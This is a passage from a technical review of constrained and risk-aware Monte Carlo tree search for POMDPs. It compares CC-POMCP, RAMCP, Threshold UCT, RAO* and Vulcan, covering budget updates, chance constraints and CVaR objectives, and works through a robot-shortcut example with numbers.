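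The multiplier λ can take a long time to settle, especially when the cost is a rare crash. Until a rollout crashes, both routes have an estimated cost of zero, so every update lowers λ. Once the shortcut's estimate is near its true value of 0.002, an update based on the shortcut raises λ by only 0.001 times the step size α_n. The step sizes must therefore add up to 1.5 million for λ to climb from 0 to 1,500, but steps of 1/n add up to only about 14 after a million rollouts.

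The designer can help by changing the units of cost. If a crash counts as 1,000 units and the limit is 1, the correct weight on cost, λ, is 1.5, which steps of 1/n could reach in two updates. But a crash on the tenth visit to the shortcut then raises the shortcut's estimated cost to 100. If this happens around the twentieth rollout, a single update would push λ to its upper bound, which is now 3.

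According to Kurečka and colleagues, the method's main limitation is that until λ settles, the rollouts come from policies that are too cautious or too risky. CC-POMCP draws a random initial λ for each search, but it could start with the final value from the previous search, which might reduce this problem.

### Continuous spaces and local prices

If a robot can turn by any angle, or a sensor can return any number, almost every rollout creates a new branch and few nodes get a second visit. Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent*, combined the search of CC-POMCP with progressive widening, which allows a node a new child only while

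number of children ≤ k · N^α

where N is the node's visit count and the constants k and α control the shape of the tree. Otherwise the rollout goes through an existing child.

The usual backup makes costs look too high because it averages in dangerous later actions that the agent would avoid. In one test problem, an agent on a line is unsure of its position and can find it by moving to a lit area, but there is a cliff just beyond. The best first move is a step of 5 towards the light. The agent can recover safely from this step, but the usual backup estimated its cost at 0.32, above the budget of 0.1. Passing up the tree only the cost of the lowest-cost action at each node reduced the estimate to zero and raised the step's share of the rollouts from 19 to 33 per cent.

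*Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) makes the same criticism of averaged costs. A robot that plans with them stays further from danger than it needs to, so that even the poor actions it simulates are safe. But taking the minimum introduces the opposite error, since the action with the lowest estimated cost may have that estimate only by chance, after few rollouts.

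Jamgochian and colleagues concede that their planners satisfy the constraint only in the limit, and that widening can miss high-cost branches. They also see a drawback in using one λ for the whole tree, because different situations call for different amounts of caution. To address this, Stocco, Chundi and colleagues (2024) give each node its own λ in *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent*. A new node starts with its parent's λ, and the search then adjusts the node's value according to the cost of the subtree below it and the budget remaining at that point.

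The argument for local prices uses a small problem in which no single price leads to the best plan that meets the budget. A high price leads the search to a safe plan with little reward, and a low one leads it to a plan that breaks the budget. But a plan that no single price would select lies on or below the straight line between two other plans on a graph of reward against cost. Choosing between those two at random, with suitable probabilities, earns at least as much reward for the same expected cost. The example is therefore more persuasive for an operator who won't accept a random choice between plans.

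The experimental results are also ambiguous. In a task where an agent must open one of two doors and avoid a tiger, replacing a single Lagrange multiplier with local ones reduced the share of episodes over budget from 59 to 27 per cent, but the average reward fell from −4.8 to −16.2. A CMDP limits only the average cost, and by that standard the single multiplier did better, because it earned more reward with an average cost of 0.66, already within the budget of 0.9. In the cliff problem, local multipliers reduced the share of episodes over budget from 10 to 2 per cent with little loss of reward. Stocco and colleagues note that convergence may take longer with local multipliers, since each has to converge separately.

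Planners can also handle large problems by making the tree shallower. *Constrained Hierarchical Monte Carlo Belief-State Planning* (Jamgochian, Buurmeijer and colleagues, 2023) searches over ready-made controllers, such as "drive to the next landmark", that each run for several steps. Over ten steps, a choice of five actions per step gives almost ten million sequences, while a choice of five controllers that each run for five steps gives only 25. If every controller stays within the budget assigned to it, the planner satisfies the overall constraint after any number of rollouts, but the designer has to establish each controller's safety by other means.

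### Search for reward, then a linear program

RAMCP (risk-aware partially observable Monte Carlo planning) separates the search from the constraint. In *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018), Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues designed it to maximise expected payoff while keeping the probability of a payoff below some target at or under a risk bound. Kurečka and colleagues use the same design to limit expected cost instead.

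The search is ordinary UCT and considers only reward. When it ends, the planner treats the sampled tree as a small CMDP and solves it with a linear program. The unknowns are the numbers y(h,a), each the probability that the policy reaches node h and takes action a there. The program looks for the values that

maximise Σ y(h,a) · r(h,a) subject to Σ y(h,a) · c(h,a) ≤ Δ

where r and c are the expected reward and cost of the step. The values of y at the root must add up to 1. At every other node they must add up to the probability of arriving there, which is y for the preceding action times the chance of the outcome that leads to the node. For the robot, the program maximises 5y(long) + 8y(short) under the limit 0.002y(short) ≤ 0.001, and the solution is again 0.5 for each route. The planner draws its action from the root probabilities.

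Randomised policies earned much more reward than deterministic ones in Chatterjee and colleagues' experiments. In a maze with 67,584 states and a risk bound of 0.41, the randomised policy earned 1,167 on average, while the best deterministic policy from the same kind of tree earned 645. In a smaller maze with a bound of 0.3, the figures were 696 and 107.

The original RAMCP is also careful about what it hasn't seen. It keeps a separate tree of the simulated histories that reached the target payoff, and starts with an upper bound of 1 on the risk at each node. The bound falls only as the search finds successful histories:

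U(h,a) = 1 − Σ_o p(o | h,a) · (1 − U(h,a,o))

where o runs over the possible observations and U(h,a,o) is the bound at the node that follows. The bound for a node is the lowest among its actions. If the robot's target is to cross without a crash, a single safe rollout on the shortcut lowers the bound there from 1 to 1 − 0.998 = 0.002. An outcome that no rollout has produced counts as a failure, so unlike an observed frequency, the bound cannot be too low.

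This works only because RAMCP computes p(o | h,a) from the true transition probabilities. If it used observed frequencies, it would again treat a crash that no rollout has produced as impossible. But computing exact probabilities makes the method slow in partially observable problems, so Chatterjee and colleagues suggest using sampled approximations instead, which would weaken the guarantees.

This method has a weakness because reward alone decides where the tree grows, and the linear program can combine only the actions and outcomes in the tree. If all the safe plans have low rewards, the search explores them last, and the program may have no acceptable plan to choose. Kurečka and colleagues report that this problem is worst when costs and rewards are unrelated. A search guided by reward learns to avoid a trap that destroys the agent, because the trap also ends the agent's rewards, but it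 doesn't learn to avoid a trap that only adds a cost.

RAMCP, developed by Chatterjee and colleagues, detects that it has no plan that meets the risk bound when U at the root is above that bound. It can then report this to the operator, and it switches to the action with the lowest U. They prove that, after the first search, the probability of missing the target is at most the larger of the risk bound and U at the root. The search may still have wasted most of its rollouts on plans that the constraint rules out.

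### A Pareto curve at every node

Threshold UCT uses cost information during the search without first finding the right penalty per unit of cost. Each node stores an estimate of its Pareto curve, the set of cost and reward pairs in which neither can improve without making the other worse. Policies may randomise, so the curve consists of straight segments and the planner stores only the corners. In the robot example, the corners at the root are (0, 5) and (0.002, 8), with the cost first. The planner reaches the points between them by choosing randomly between the two corner policies with different probabilities.

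The backup combines whole curves where ordinary UCT would update an average. Without discounts, Kurečka and colleagues' equations are

P(h,a) = prune( Σ_t p(t | h,a) · [ (c,r) + P(h,a,t) ] )

P(h) = prune( ⋃_a P(h,a) )

P(h,a,t) is the curve at the node that follows outcome t, and (c,r) is the cost and reward of the step. The first line averages one point from each outcome's curve, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities, for every combination of points. The second line pools the points of all actions. "Prune" removes every point that some mixture of the others matches or beats.

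Suppose the robot finds out after leaving its depot whether the ground is dry (probability 0.8) or wet (0.2). The shortcut crashes with probability 0.0005 on dry ground and 0.008 on wet ground, so the average is still 0.002. The backup then produces four combinations:

| When the robot takes the shortcut | Crash probability | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 5 |
| Only on dry ground | 0.0004 | 7.4 |
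| Only on wet ground | 0.0016 | 5.6 |
| Always | 0.002 | 8 |

Pruning removes the option of taking the shortcut only on wet ground, and the other three points form the curve at the depot.

To choose an action, the planner finds the corners just below and just above the threshold, with costs c_low and c_high. It gives the upper one the probability

(Δ − c_low) / (c_high − c_low)

so that the expected cost is exactly Δ. With a limit of 0.001, the robot mixes "only on dry ground" with "always" and gives the latter a probability of 0.375. The reward is 7.625, compared with 6.5 for a fair coin that ignores the ground. If every point is above the threshold, the planner takes the action with the lowest cost, and if every point is below it, the action with the highest reward.

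Threshold UCT uses the same procedure to direct its rollouts, with an exploration bonus of

C · α(h) · √( ln N(h) / (N(h,a) + 1) )

where C is a constant and α(h) is the gap between the largest and smallest values achievable at the node. The planner adds the bonus to the reward of every point on the action's curve and subtracts it from the cost, so an action with few visits looks both better and safer than its record. New nodes also receive the point (0, 0), in case the default policy failed to find a safe way on. In the benchmarks, each reward is 1 and a single cost is between 0.02 and 1. The robot's figures are further apart. A bonus scaled to the reward gap of 3 would swamp crash probabilities of a few thousandths, and every route would look free of risk during the search. A designer would have to scale the two bonuses separately.

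The mixing formula is exact only if the curve is exact. Suppose that 400 rollouts have taken the shortcut in the original one-step problem. If none crashed, the planner always takes the shortcut. If one crashed, the estimated cost is 0.0025 and the planner takes the shortcut with probability 0.4. If two crashed, that probability is 0.2. On average over all searches, the robot takes the shortcut 63 per cent of the time and crashes with probability 0.0013. This exceeds the limit of 0.001, even though the cost estimate is correct on average. The cruder rule of rejecting the shortcut after any crash gives a crash probability of 0.0009, which is within the limit. The same calculation applies to CC-POMCP and to a linear program that uses observed frequencies, because they mix the routes in the same proportions.

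Storing curves also takes time. If every step has two possible outcomes and pruning removes nothing, the number of segments can double at each level of the tree, reaching about a thousand after ten levels. On small grid maps with the same short time limit, Threshold UCT averaged 324 rollouts per decision, while CC-POMCP averaged 954. If all the rollouts went over the robot's shortcut, the chance of seeing at least one crash would be 48 per cent with 324 rollouts and 85 per cent with 954.

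Kurečka and colleagues argue that each rollout contributes more in Threshold UCT, because the planner can use the stored curves at any threshold. Threshold UCT's disadvantage in number of rollouts also shrinks when the simulator is slow. In their model of traffic in Manhattan, Threshold UCT averaged 387 rollouts and CC-POMCP averaged 349.

### What remains of the budget after each outcome

All three planners search again after every step, so they must recalculate the remaining budget each time. Subtracting the cost already incurred isn't enough. In an example from Kurečka and colleagues, a gamble that costs C with probability one half adds at least C/2 to the policy's expected cost, even when the gamble is won.

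CC-POMCP's main loop handles randomised actions correctly but ignores their outcomes. If the planner chose the action without tossing a coin, the new budget is

Δ′ = (Δ − c̄) / γ

where c̄ is the average immediate cost of the action. The appendix of the Threshold UCT paper shows what can go wrong. The budget is 0.5 and there is no discount. The first action costs nothing and leads to state s₂ or state s₃ with equal probability. In s₃ the agent always incurs a cost of 1. In s₂ it can obtain reward by accepting some cost.

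The bad outcome contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the expected cost, which is the entire budget, so the agent may not incur any cost in s₂. But CC-POMCP keeps its budget at 0.5 after either outcome. In s₂ it spends the 0.5, and in s₃ it cannot avoid the cost of 1. The expected total is

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75

This exceeds the limit by half. The rule gives the same result even when all the estimates are exact, so a lack of rollouts is not the cause. A correct update sets the budget to 0 in s₂ and 1 in s₃.

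Kurečka and colleagues require two properties of an update. The budgets handed out must not exceed the current one on average:

Δ ≥ E[c + γΔ′]

Each new budget must also be large enough for the planned continuation. If c_t is the future cost that the plan assigns to outcome t, then

Δ′ ≥ c_t

whenever the current budget is achievable. Both conditions use the planner's estimated probabilities. CC-POMCP's update meets the first condition in the example, because the average of 0.5 and 0.5 is 0.5, but fails the second in s₃, where the agent needs 1. RAMCP takes a separate budget for each outcome from its linear program. Kurečka and colleagues found that it can still violate the first condition, and then the budget grows until the constraint has no effect.

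Threshold UCT starts its update from the action the robot took. If the planner chose randomly between two corners, it replaces Δ with the cost of the corner it drew, c_low or c_high. The rest of the update depends on where the resulting value, Δ_act, lies on the action's curve.

The budget normally lies between the lowest and highest costs on the curve. The planner picks one point on each outcome's curve so that the costs average to Δ_act and the expected reward is as high as possible. The new budget is the cost at the point chosen for the outcome that occurs. At the depot, with Δ = 0.001, the robot gets a budget of 0.0005 if the ground is dry and 0.003 if it is wet, which average to 0.8 × 0.0005 + 0.2 × 0.003 = 0.001. CC-POMCP's rule ignores the outcome, which can waste part of a budget as well as overrun it. Here it would leave 0.001 in both cases, more than the robot can use on dry ground,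 and the expected reward would be 7.475 instead of 7.625.

If Δ_act is above the highest cost on the curve, there is a surplus. The planner could discard it without any apparent loss, but the estimated costs may be too low. It therefore shares the surplus among the outcomes:

Δ′ = c_t + (Δ_act − c_max) · (B − c_t) / (c̄ + γB − c_max)

c_max is the highest cost on the curve, and B is an upper bound on the cost of any complete episode. If no rollout has incurred a cost, c_t, c̄ and c_max are all zero and, without discounting, the whole budget carries over. A crash that first appears in a later search can still count against that budget.

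The budget can also be too small for any known plan. If the lowest cost on the curve is c_min and Δ_act is below it, the planner charges the whole shortfall to the outcome that occurred:

Δ′ = c_t − (c_min − Δ_act) / (γ · p(t | h,a))

Suppose the lowest-cost plan costs 0.6, the budget is 0.5, and an outcome with probability 0.25 and a planned cost of 0.6 occurs. The plan exceeded the budget by 0.1, so the new budget is 0.6 − 0.1/0.25 = 0.2. This is still too small, so the planner continues to minimise cost unless new rollouts find a lower-cost plan. If the search has not yet expanded the outcome, the planner only subtracts the immediate cost from the budget and adjusts for the discount.

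A possible defence is that Lee and colleagues write that the next budget should be the expected future cost at the belief the agent has actually reached, although their main loop sets it differently. This rule gives the required budgets of 0 in s₂ and 1 in s₃, but they note that it assumes exact values, which CC-POMCP obtains only after infinitely many rollouts.

A policy can keep expected cost within the budget on average and still exceed it after some observations. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rover that can drive through either of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward but is rocky with probability 0.5, and rocks cause wheel damage that costs 10. The budget is 5. Before the rover chooses, a sensor that is right 80 per cent of the time reports on the terrain. The expected cost of tunnel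 A is 8 if the sensor reports rocks and 2 if it doesn't. Because the average is 5, the policy with the most expected reward within the budget enters tunnel A either way. In half of all runs, the rover therefore enters tunnel A after a report of rocks, when its expected cost is over budget and a safe tunnel is available. Ho and colleagues call this stochastic self-destruction.

Threshold UCT's update would allow this behaviour and assign budgets of 8 and 2. Similarly, on wet ground it allows the robot three times the operator's limit because dry ground uses so little of the budget. Ho and colleagues propose a stricter problem, in which the cost so far plus the expected future cost must stay within the original budget after every history. The budget then changes by the same formula as in CC-POMCP, and if any policy meets the constraints, some deterministic policy is optimal. The robot would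 take the shortcut only on dry ground, for a reward of 7.4. This gives up 0.225 of reward per trip, but the robot never has to choose at random.

The stricter rule doesn't justify CC-POMCP's behavior in the counterexample, because it would forbid the first action, which can lead to s₃ and an unavoidable cost of 1. CC-POMCP checks only the average cost when it plans at the root, but then updates the budget as if every branch had to satisfy the limit separately.

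### Planners from 2025 and 2026

*Cost-Awareness in Tree-Search LLM Planning* (2025) uses a simpler design, in which the reward for reaching the goal is 100 minus the cost incurred so far. This is equivalent to fixing the cost weight λ at 1, so the planner prefers lower-cost plans but has no cost limit.

*Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) also uses an adjustable weight λ, but applies it to the CVaR of the cost instead of the mean. The search uses CVaR estimates from individual rollouts to update λ together with a budget that affects the policy at each node.

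*MoFlow* (2026) plans workflows for language models. It builds on convex-hull tree search, a multi-objective method with a backup that resembles Threshold UCT's. A language model proposes the actions and carries them out, so the set of actions isn't fixed in advance and the same action can produce different workflows. MoFlow looks for a range of good trade-offs, whereas Threshold UCT looks for the best policy under a given limit.

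*Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (2026) includes the remaining budget in the state. The planner chooses an experiment, samples a few possible results, and updates the budget in each branch before planning the next experiment. This is enough when the budget is money or materials, because no branch can spend more than is left. A limit on expected cost is harder to track because one branch can go over the limit if another stays far enough under it.

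## How do planners limit the probability of failure?

A planner that limits expected cost can also limit the probability of failure if the designer assigns a cost of 1 to the first failure in an episode and 0 to everything else. The total cost of each episode is then either 0 or 1, so the expected total cost equals the probability of failure.

A planner that uses expected cost to limit the probability of failure must assign zero cost to every failure after the first in a run. Suppose a robot has a 0.001 chance of sliding into a forbidden strip and then spends five steps there. If every step in the strip has a cost of 1, the expected cost is 0.005, and a planner with a limit of 0.002 rejects the plan even though its probability of failure is only 0.001.

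The simulator therefore has to track whether a failure has already happened. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) ends the episode at any failure, because it is concerned with disasters such as the loss of an exploration vehicle. If the episode continues after a failure, the designer can add a yes-or-no flag to the state, which at most doubles the number of states. When the robot can't observe its failures, the flag is hidden too, and the planner's belief has to include it.

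Costs must also count in full however late they occur, and *Bi-directional Value Learning for Risk-aware Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019) rules out discounting them. With a discount factor of 0.95, a crash 20 steps ahead counts as only 0.36 of a crash, so a plan that crashes in 2.8 per cent of episodes could appear to meet a 1 per cent limit.

With these precautions, CC-POMCP, RAMCP and Threshold UCT can all handle a chance constraint. Other algorithms use the fact that, unlike general costs, failure can occur only once per episode, and a later step matters only if the robot survives the earlier ones.

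### Risk from one step to the next

Let r be the probability that the next action causes a failure. The execution risk of a policy after history h, written er(h), is then

er(h) = r + (1 − r) · E[ er(h′) | the robot survives the step ]

where h′ is the history one step later. At the horizon the execution risk is zero, so a planner can work backwards from there. If the robot takes the shortcut twice, the total is 0.002 + 0.998 × 0.002 = 0.003996, slightly less than twice the risk of one crossing.

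If a robot is unsure of its position, surviving a step gives it evidence about where it is. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that it stands a metre too far left, where any step forward hits a wall. If the first step succeeds, the robot must be in the right place, and a second step is safe. The execution risk of the two steps is therefore 0.1. A planner that keeps the old belief after the first step counts the same 10 per cent again and overestimates the risk as 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

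The error can also make the estimated risk too low. Suppose the obstacle on the left is a single pillar with open ground behind it, and the correct lane has an icy patch where the second step crashes with probability 0.1. The true risk is now 0.19. If the simulation lets the misplaced robot pass through the pillar and counts it as safe on the other side, the second step seems to have a risk of 0.09, and the total comes to 0.181.

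The planner must remove the failed cases from the belief before it simulates the next step. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, derived execution risk systematically for partially observable problems. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* describes how to remove failed cases when the belief is made of sampled positions. The planner discards the unsafe samples and redraws from the safe ones until it has the original number. It keeps a second, ordinary belief for calculating rewards.

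### Dividing one limit among many decisions

Suppose the operator allows a 1 per cent chance of failure per episode, and the planner applies this limit afresh at each of 20 decisions. Every decision may then use the full 1 per cent, and the chance of at least one failure can reach

1 − 0.99^20 = 0.182

Each search produces a plan that keeps the probability of failure within the limit by taking a risk now and avoiding risk later. But the next search replaces that plan and starts with the full limit again, so it can take another risk immediately. Over many searches, the total probability of failure can exceed the limit even though every individual plan satisfies it.

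Dividing the limit equally among the decisions prevents this. If each of the 20 decisions may add at most 0.05 per cent to the probability of failure, the total cannot exceed 1 per cent, because the probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities. But equal shares are inefficient when taking a risk helps more at some steps than at others, or when a useful action needs more than one share.

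The recursion suggests a better method. The planner charges each risk to the limit as the robot takes it, and after a step with risk r that the robot survives, the remaining limit is

Δ′ = (Δ − r) / (1 − r)

The update divides by 1 − r because the later risk applies only to episodes that survive this step. If the step has several possible outcomes, each has its own limit, and the average of these limits must not exceed Δ′. Without the division, this is CC-POMCP's update for undiscounted costs, and the two updates differ little when risks are small.

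Now let the robot make 20 crossings in a shift, with a 1 per cent limit on crashing during the shift. The three rules give very different results:

| Rule | Shortcuts taken | Crash probability | Reward if no crash occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh 1% limit at each crossing | 20 | 3.9% | 160 |
| Equal share of 0.05% per crossing | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| One limit, reduced after each shortcut | 5 | 0.996% | 115 |

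The fresh limit permits 3.9 per cent here instead of 18 because the shortcut uses only a fifth of each allowance.

### RAO*: searching with bounds on risk

RAO*, an algorithm by Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, finds the best deterministic policy for a chance-constrained POMDP with a finite horizon. It calculates with the model's probabilities instead of running rollouts. *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes how RAO* gradually builds a graph of the beliefs the robot could reach, using an estimate of future reward to guide the search and an estimate of future risk to prune it.

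RAO*'s estimates of reward and risk must both be optimistic, because the search might discard the best policy if it underestimated reward or overestimated risk. The immediate risk of the next action is a simple lower bound on risk. RAO* repeatedly picks the policy that looks best under these estimates, extends the graph where that policy reaches unexplored states, and recalculates.

The lower bounds also show when a branch is too dangerous to keep. After an action with immediate risk r, the most risk that the branch for outcome o can have is

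[ (Δ − r)/(1 − r) − Σ p(o′) · er_min(o′) ] / p(o)

The sum runs over the other outcomes o′, p is the probability of an outcome given survival, and er_min is the lower bound on the risk that follows it. The result is the share left for o if the risk after every other outcome equals its lower bound.

In the depot example, the ground is wet with probability 0.2, and the shortcut's risk is 0.008 when it is wet and 0.0005 when it is dry. The long route is always available, so the lower bound on risk is zero in both branches. With a limit of 0.001, the wet branch may have a risk of at most 0.001/0.2 = 0.005, which rules out the shortcut. The dry branch may have a risk of up to 0.001/0.8 = 0.00125, so the shortcut is still allowed.

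Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023) point out in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* that passing this test is necessary but not sufficient for meeting the limit. If the limit is 0.0018, the wet branch may have a risk of up to 0.009 and the dry branch up to 0.00225, so the shortcut is not pruned in either. A policy that takes it in both has a total risk of 0.002, above the limit. The program still has to check the combinations that remain after pruning.

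Stopping RAO* early is also dangerous because its risk estimate is optimistic. Chatterjee and colleagues note that the true risk of the current policy can be much larger than RAO*'s estimate, because the estimate includes only a lower bound on the risk from the unexplored part of the policy. If that bound is zero, a crash one step beyond the explored graph adds nothing to the estimate.

RAO* is likely to be stopped early on large problems. According to Ayton and Williams, it may have to recompute the best policy whenever it adds states, and in the worst case it goes through every possible policy. To move part of the work to before the drive, *Hybrid Risk-Aware Conditional Planning with Applications in Autonomous Vehicles* introduces an iterative version of RAO* and a library of ready-made manoeuvres, so the planner can look up sequences of manoeuvres on the road.

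### Vulcan: a limit that each history can meet by itself

RAO* has to evaluate all branches together, since the risk allowed in one depends on the risk taken in the others. Ayton and Williams removed this dependence so that they could use UCT. Their algorithm, Vulcan, evaluates each simulated history on its own.

For a history in which the robot survives to the horizon, let S be the product of the survival probabilities of its steps. Vulcan computes the sequence execution risk

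ser = (1 − S) / S = 1/S − 1

and requires it to be at most Δ. For a history that ends in failure, ser is zero by definition. Ayton and Williams prove that if every history of a policy meets this condition, the policy's execution risk is at most Δ.

The proof shows that the average of ser over all histories equals the execution risk. If there is only one safe history, it occurs with probability S, so the average is S · (1/S − 1) = 1 − S, the probability of failure. If there are several safe histories, dividing the probability of each by its own S gives the probability it would have if the robot were certain to survive every step. These quotients add up to 1, and the original probabilities add up to 1 minus the execution risk. The average ser is the difference between the two sums, which equals the execution risk.

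Vulcan uses ordinary UCT, except that it deletes actions to limit risk. When a simulated history reaches the horizon with too high a ser, Vulcan deletes the last action and continues from the state before it. If no actions remain in that state, it also deletes the action that led there. Finally, for each chosen action, Vulcan checks the immediate outcomes that no rollout has sampled, and deletes the action if any of them breaks the limit.

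Vulcan works even if no rollout crashes, because it computes the risk of each step from a model, such as the probability that an uncertain position overlaps an obstacle. It uses sampling only to explore what else might happen. The proof would no longer apply if a designer replaced these calculated risks with observed crash frequencies.

Judging histories separately reduces the reward somewhat. Over the 20-crossing shift, four shortcuts give a ser of 0.0080 and five give 0.01006. Vulcan therefore allows only four under the 1 per cent limit, for a reward of 112, although the true risk of five is just below 1 per cent. Vulcan also can't offset a dangerous branch with a safe one. If the robot at the depot has a limit of 0.002, always taking the shortcut just meets the limit and earns 8, but Vulcan rejects the shortcut on wet ground and earns 7.4.

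Ayton and Williams measured the loss in a game with three slot machines. The player learns the payout odds while playing, and each play has a 0.0005 to 0.0015 chance of a breakdown that ends the game. For games of two to eight plays, the policies that Vulcan converges to earned at most 3.3 per cent less than the best deterministic policy, though the loss exceeded 6 per cent for some other limits on the probability of failure. With ten plays and a limit of 0.0125, RAO* took almost an hour to find the optimum, while Vulcan always returned a complete policy within 310 seconds, with a reward 1.2 per cent lower on average. For games of up to seven plays, however, RAO* was about twice as fast as Vulcan.

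When Vulcan had less time, its policies sometimes had higher predicted reward than those from longer runs, because the search had not yet found the unlikely histories that break the limit. The guarantee covers only the part of the policy that the search has explored, as if the episode ended at the edge of the tree. A planner designed to look only a few steps ahead has the same weakness and can lead the robot into a corridor where every continuation beyond the planner's horizon is too dangerous.

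Vulcan also accepts a risk limit that rises with expected reward, provided each additional unit of reward raises the limit by no more than the previous unit did. Ayton and Williams ran it with such a limit for three minutes on a simulated exploration task with about 3.5 × 10^13 possible histories. The vehicle went through a narrow gap between obstacles when its measurements indicated enough reward, and avoided the gap when they didn't.

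### A limit at the start or at every later belief

Ayton and Williams accept a limit on every history in exchange for a faster search. Other researchers want a similar limit for its own sake, because a limit that applies only at the root allows what Ho and colleagues call stochastic self-destruction. At the depot, a root limit of 0.002 lets the robot take the shortcut on wet ground, even though the risk there is four times the limit. An operator who answers only for the number of crashes per year has no reason to object, since 0.2 per cent of trips end in a crash, as agreed, but one who has to defend each decision on the information available at the time would want the limit to hold again once the ground is known to be wet. Applying it again reduces the reward by 0.6 per trip.

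Zhitnikov and Indelman write that RAO* partly fixes the problem by enforcing the constraint at every later belief, but that nobody has settled how to choose the limit at each depth. The amount of protection depends on that choice. If the later limits are shares of the root limit, the wet branch can receive its full 0.008 whenever the total allows it, so the later limits add no protection. If every belief has the same limit of 0.002, the robot must take the long route on wet ground. The root limit must also stay in force, because resetting it after every step would bring back the 18 per cent.

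Replanning can reduce the reward of a plan made under a cost limit at the root. In the rover problem of Ho and colleagues, the best such plan enters the rocky tunnel whatever the sensor reports, and earns 12. If the rover replans with the same limit after a report of rocks, the rocky tunnel exceeds the limit, so the rover switches to the other tunnel. The average reward falls to 6.1. Their planner accounts for the limit applying again at later steps, so it commits to the safe tunnel from the start and earns 10.

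On the four other test problems, enforcing the cost limit after every history reduced the reward by widely varying amounts. The reward fell only from 11.98 to 11.77 on the larger of two maps where a rover collects rock samples, but from 10.43 to 6.52 on the smaller one. Across all five problems, the planner with a limit only at the root broke the later limits in 41 to 75 per cent of runs, and the stricter planner never did. The first planner may still have met its own constraint, which applied only to the average cost.

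Zhitnikov and Indelman propose a different kind of limit, on the beliefs themselves:

P( at every step, the belief gives the robot a probability of at least δ of being safe ) ≥ 1 − ε

Suppose one plan has a 1 per cent risk whatever the robot observes, and another is safe except after one sensor reading in a hundred, when a crash is certain. A chance constraint at the root treats the two plans alike. With δ = 0.99 and ε = 0, the new condition accepts the first and rejects the second. But it doesn't limit the total risk over the episode. Twenty steps that each have a safety probability of 0.99 all pass, though their combined failure probability can again reach 18 per cent. To guarantee 1 per cent over 20 steps, δ would have to be about 0.9995, which means that none of the positions in a belief of 500 samples may be unsafe.

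Checking this condition takes little computation. If the planner is set to simulate 100 sequences of observations and ε is 0.05, it can accept a plan after 95 safe sequences and reject it after the sixth unsafe one. With ε = 0, the planner can delete an action after finding a single unsafe belief, and the remaining actions need no further check.

In 2025 the same researchers built the ε = 0 version into a Monte Carlo tree search, in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*. The search tests each new belief as it descends the tree, before and after the simulated observation. The belief before the observation averages over everything the robot might see, so testing it can reveal a danger that the few sampled observations missed.

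When the planner deletes an action, it also removes that action's rollouts from the averages further up the tree. Suppose 60 rollouts from a state took a safe action and returned 5 on average, while 40 took an action that later proved unsafe and returned 8 on average. The average over all 100 rollouts is 6.2, but the robot can expect only 5 from the safe action. If the planner didn't correct the average, it might steer the robot towards this state for a reward that requires the deleted action.

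The rule becomes stricter as the search continues, because each new belief could violate it. If the model allows arbitrarily large random movements, as a normal distribution does, the search will eventually find an unsafe belief after every action and delete all the actions. Zhitnikov and Indelman therefore assume that movements are bounded, which is reasonable for a real robot. For a variant of the planner, they prove that the reward estimates converge to those of the best policy that meets the condition, and that the probability of an error of a given size falls exponentially with the number of rollouts. They don't prove a rate for the safety condition, and they assume without proof that if its estimate converges, it converges to the right value.

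## How can a search avoid the worst outcomes instead of maximising the average?

The planners so far maximise average reward while limiting costs or failures. A planner can also include risk in the objective itself, by scoring each action with a risk measure such as CVaR or entropic risk. For a single decision, the planner can compute this score directly from the sampled returns. In a tree, however, the search has to compute a state's score from the scores of the states that follow it. This works for averages, because the average over all branches is the weighted average of the branch averages, but it doesn't work for most risk measures.

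### Two losses and two kinds of CVaR

Suppose an episode has two independent steps, and each step loses 1 with probability 0.1. The total loss is 0 with probability 0.81, 1 with probability 0.18 and 2 with probability 0.01. With q = 0.1, the worst tenth of episodes contains all the double losses and half of the single ones, so the static CVaR is

(0.01 × 2 + 0.09 × 1) / 0.1 = 1.1

Nested CVaR starts from the last step. The losses make up the worst tenth of outcomes at that step, so its CVaR is 1, whatever happened before. The planner adds this 1 to both possible results of the first step, which gives totals of 1 and 2, and takes the CVaR again. The worst tenth of these totals is 2, so the nested CVaR is 2. A double loss happens in only one episode in a hundred, so although the planner was set to consider the worst tenth of outcomes, its score is the average loss in the worst hundredth of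 episodes.

The gap widens with every step. Over ten such steps, the static CVaR is 2.8 and the nested CVaR is 10, a total that occurs once in ten billion episodes. This compounding is the main objection to nested CVaR, and it can change decisions. Suppose the robot makes 100 crossings in a shift, and a spare robot takes over after each crash, so a crash subtracts 100 from the return but doesn't end the shift. If every crossing uses the shortcut, the worst 1% of shifts average 2.1 crashes. The static CVaR at q = 0.01 is therefore 800 − 212 = 588, which is better than the long route's 500. The nested CVaR of the same shift is 100 × (−12) = −1,200, so a nested planner takes the long route every time.

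Nested CVaR scores a state only by what can still happen from there, so the search doesn't need to track what happened earlier, and the action that looks best in advance still looks best when the robot arrives. It also suits an operator who has to defend each crossing separately and can't offset a crash against 99 safe trips.

### Why static CVaR depends on the losses so far

Now suppose that the agent can pay 0.2 to avoid the risk in the second step, and let q be 0.2. There are four possible policies:

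| When the agent pays | Static CVaR of the loss |
|---|---|
| Never | 1.0 |
| Always | 0.7 |
| Only after a first loss | 1.05 |
| Only if there was no first loss | 0.65 |

The best policy avoids the risk in the second step only if there was no loss in the first. After a first loss, the episode is already among the worst fifth, and CVaR is the average over that fifth. Taking the risk loses 0.1 on average and avoiding it loses 0.2, so the agent should take it. Without a first loss, a loss in the second step would move the episode into the worst fifth, so the agent should give up 0.2 to prevent it.

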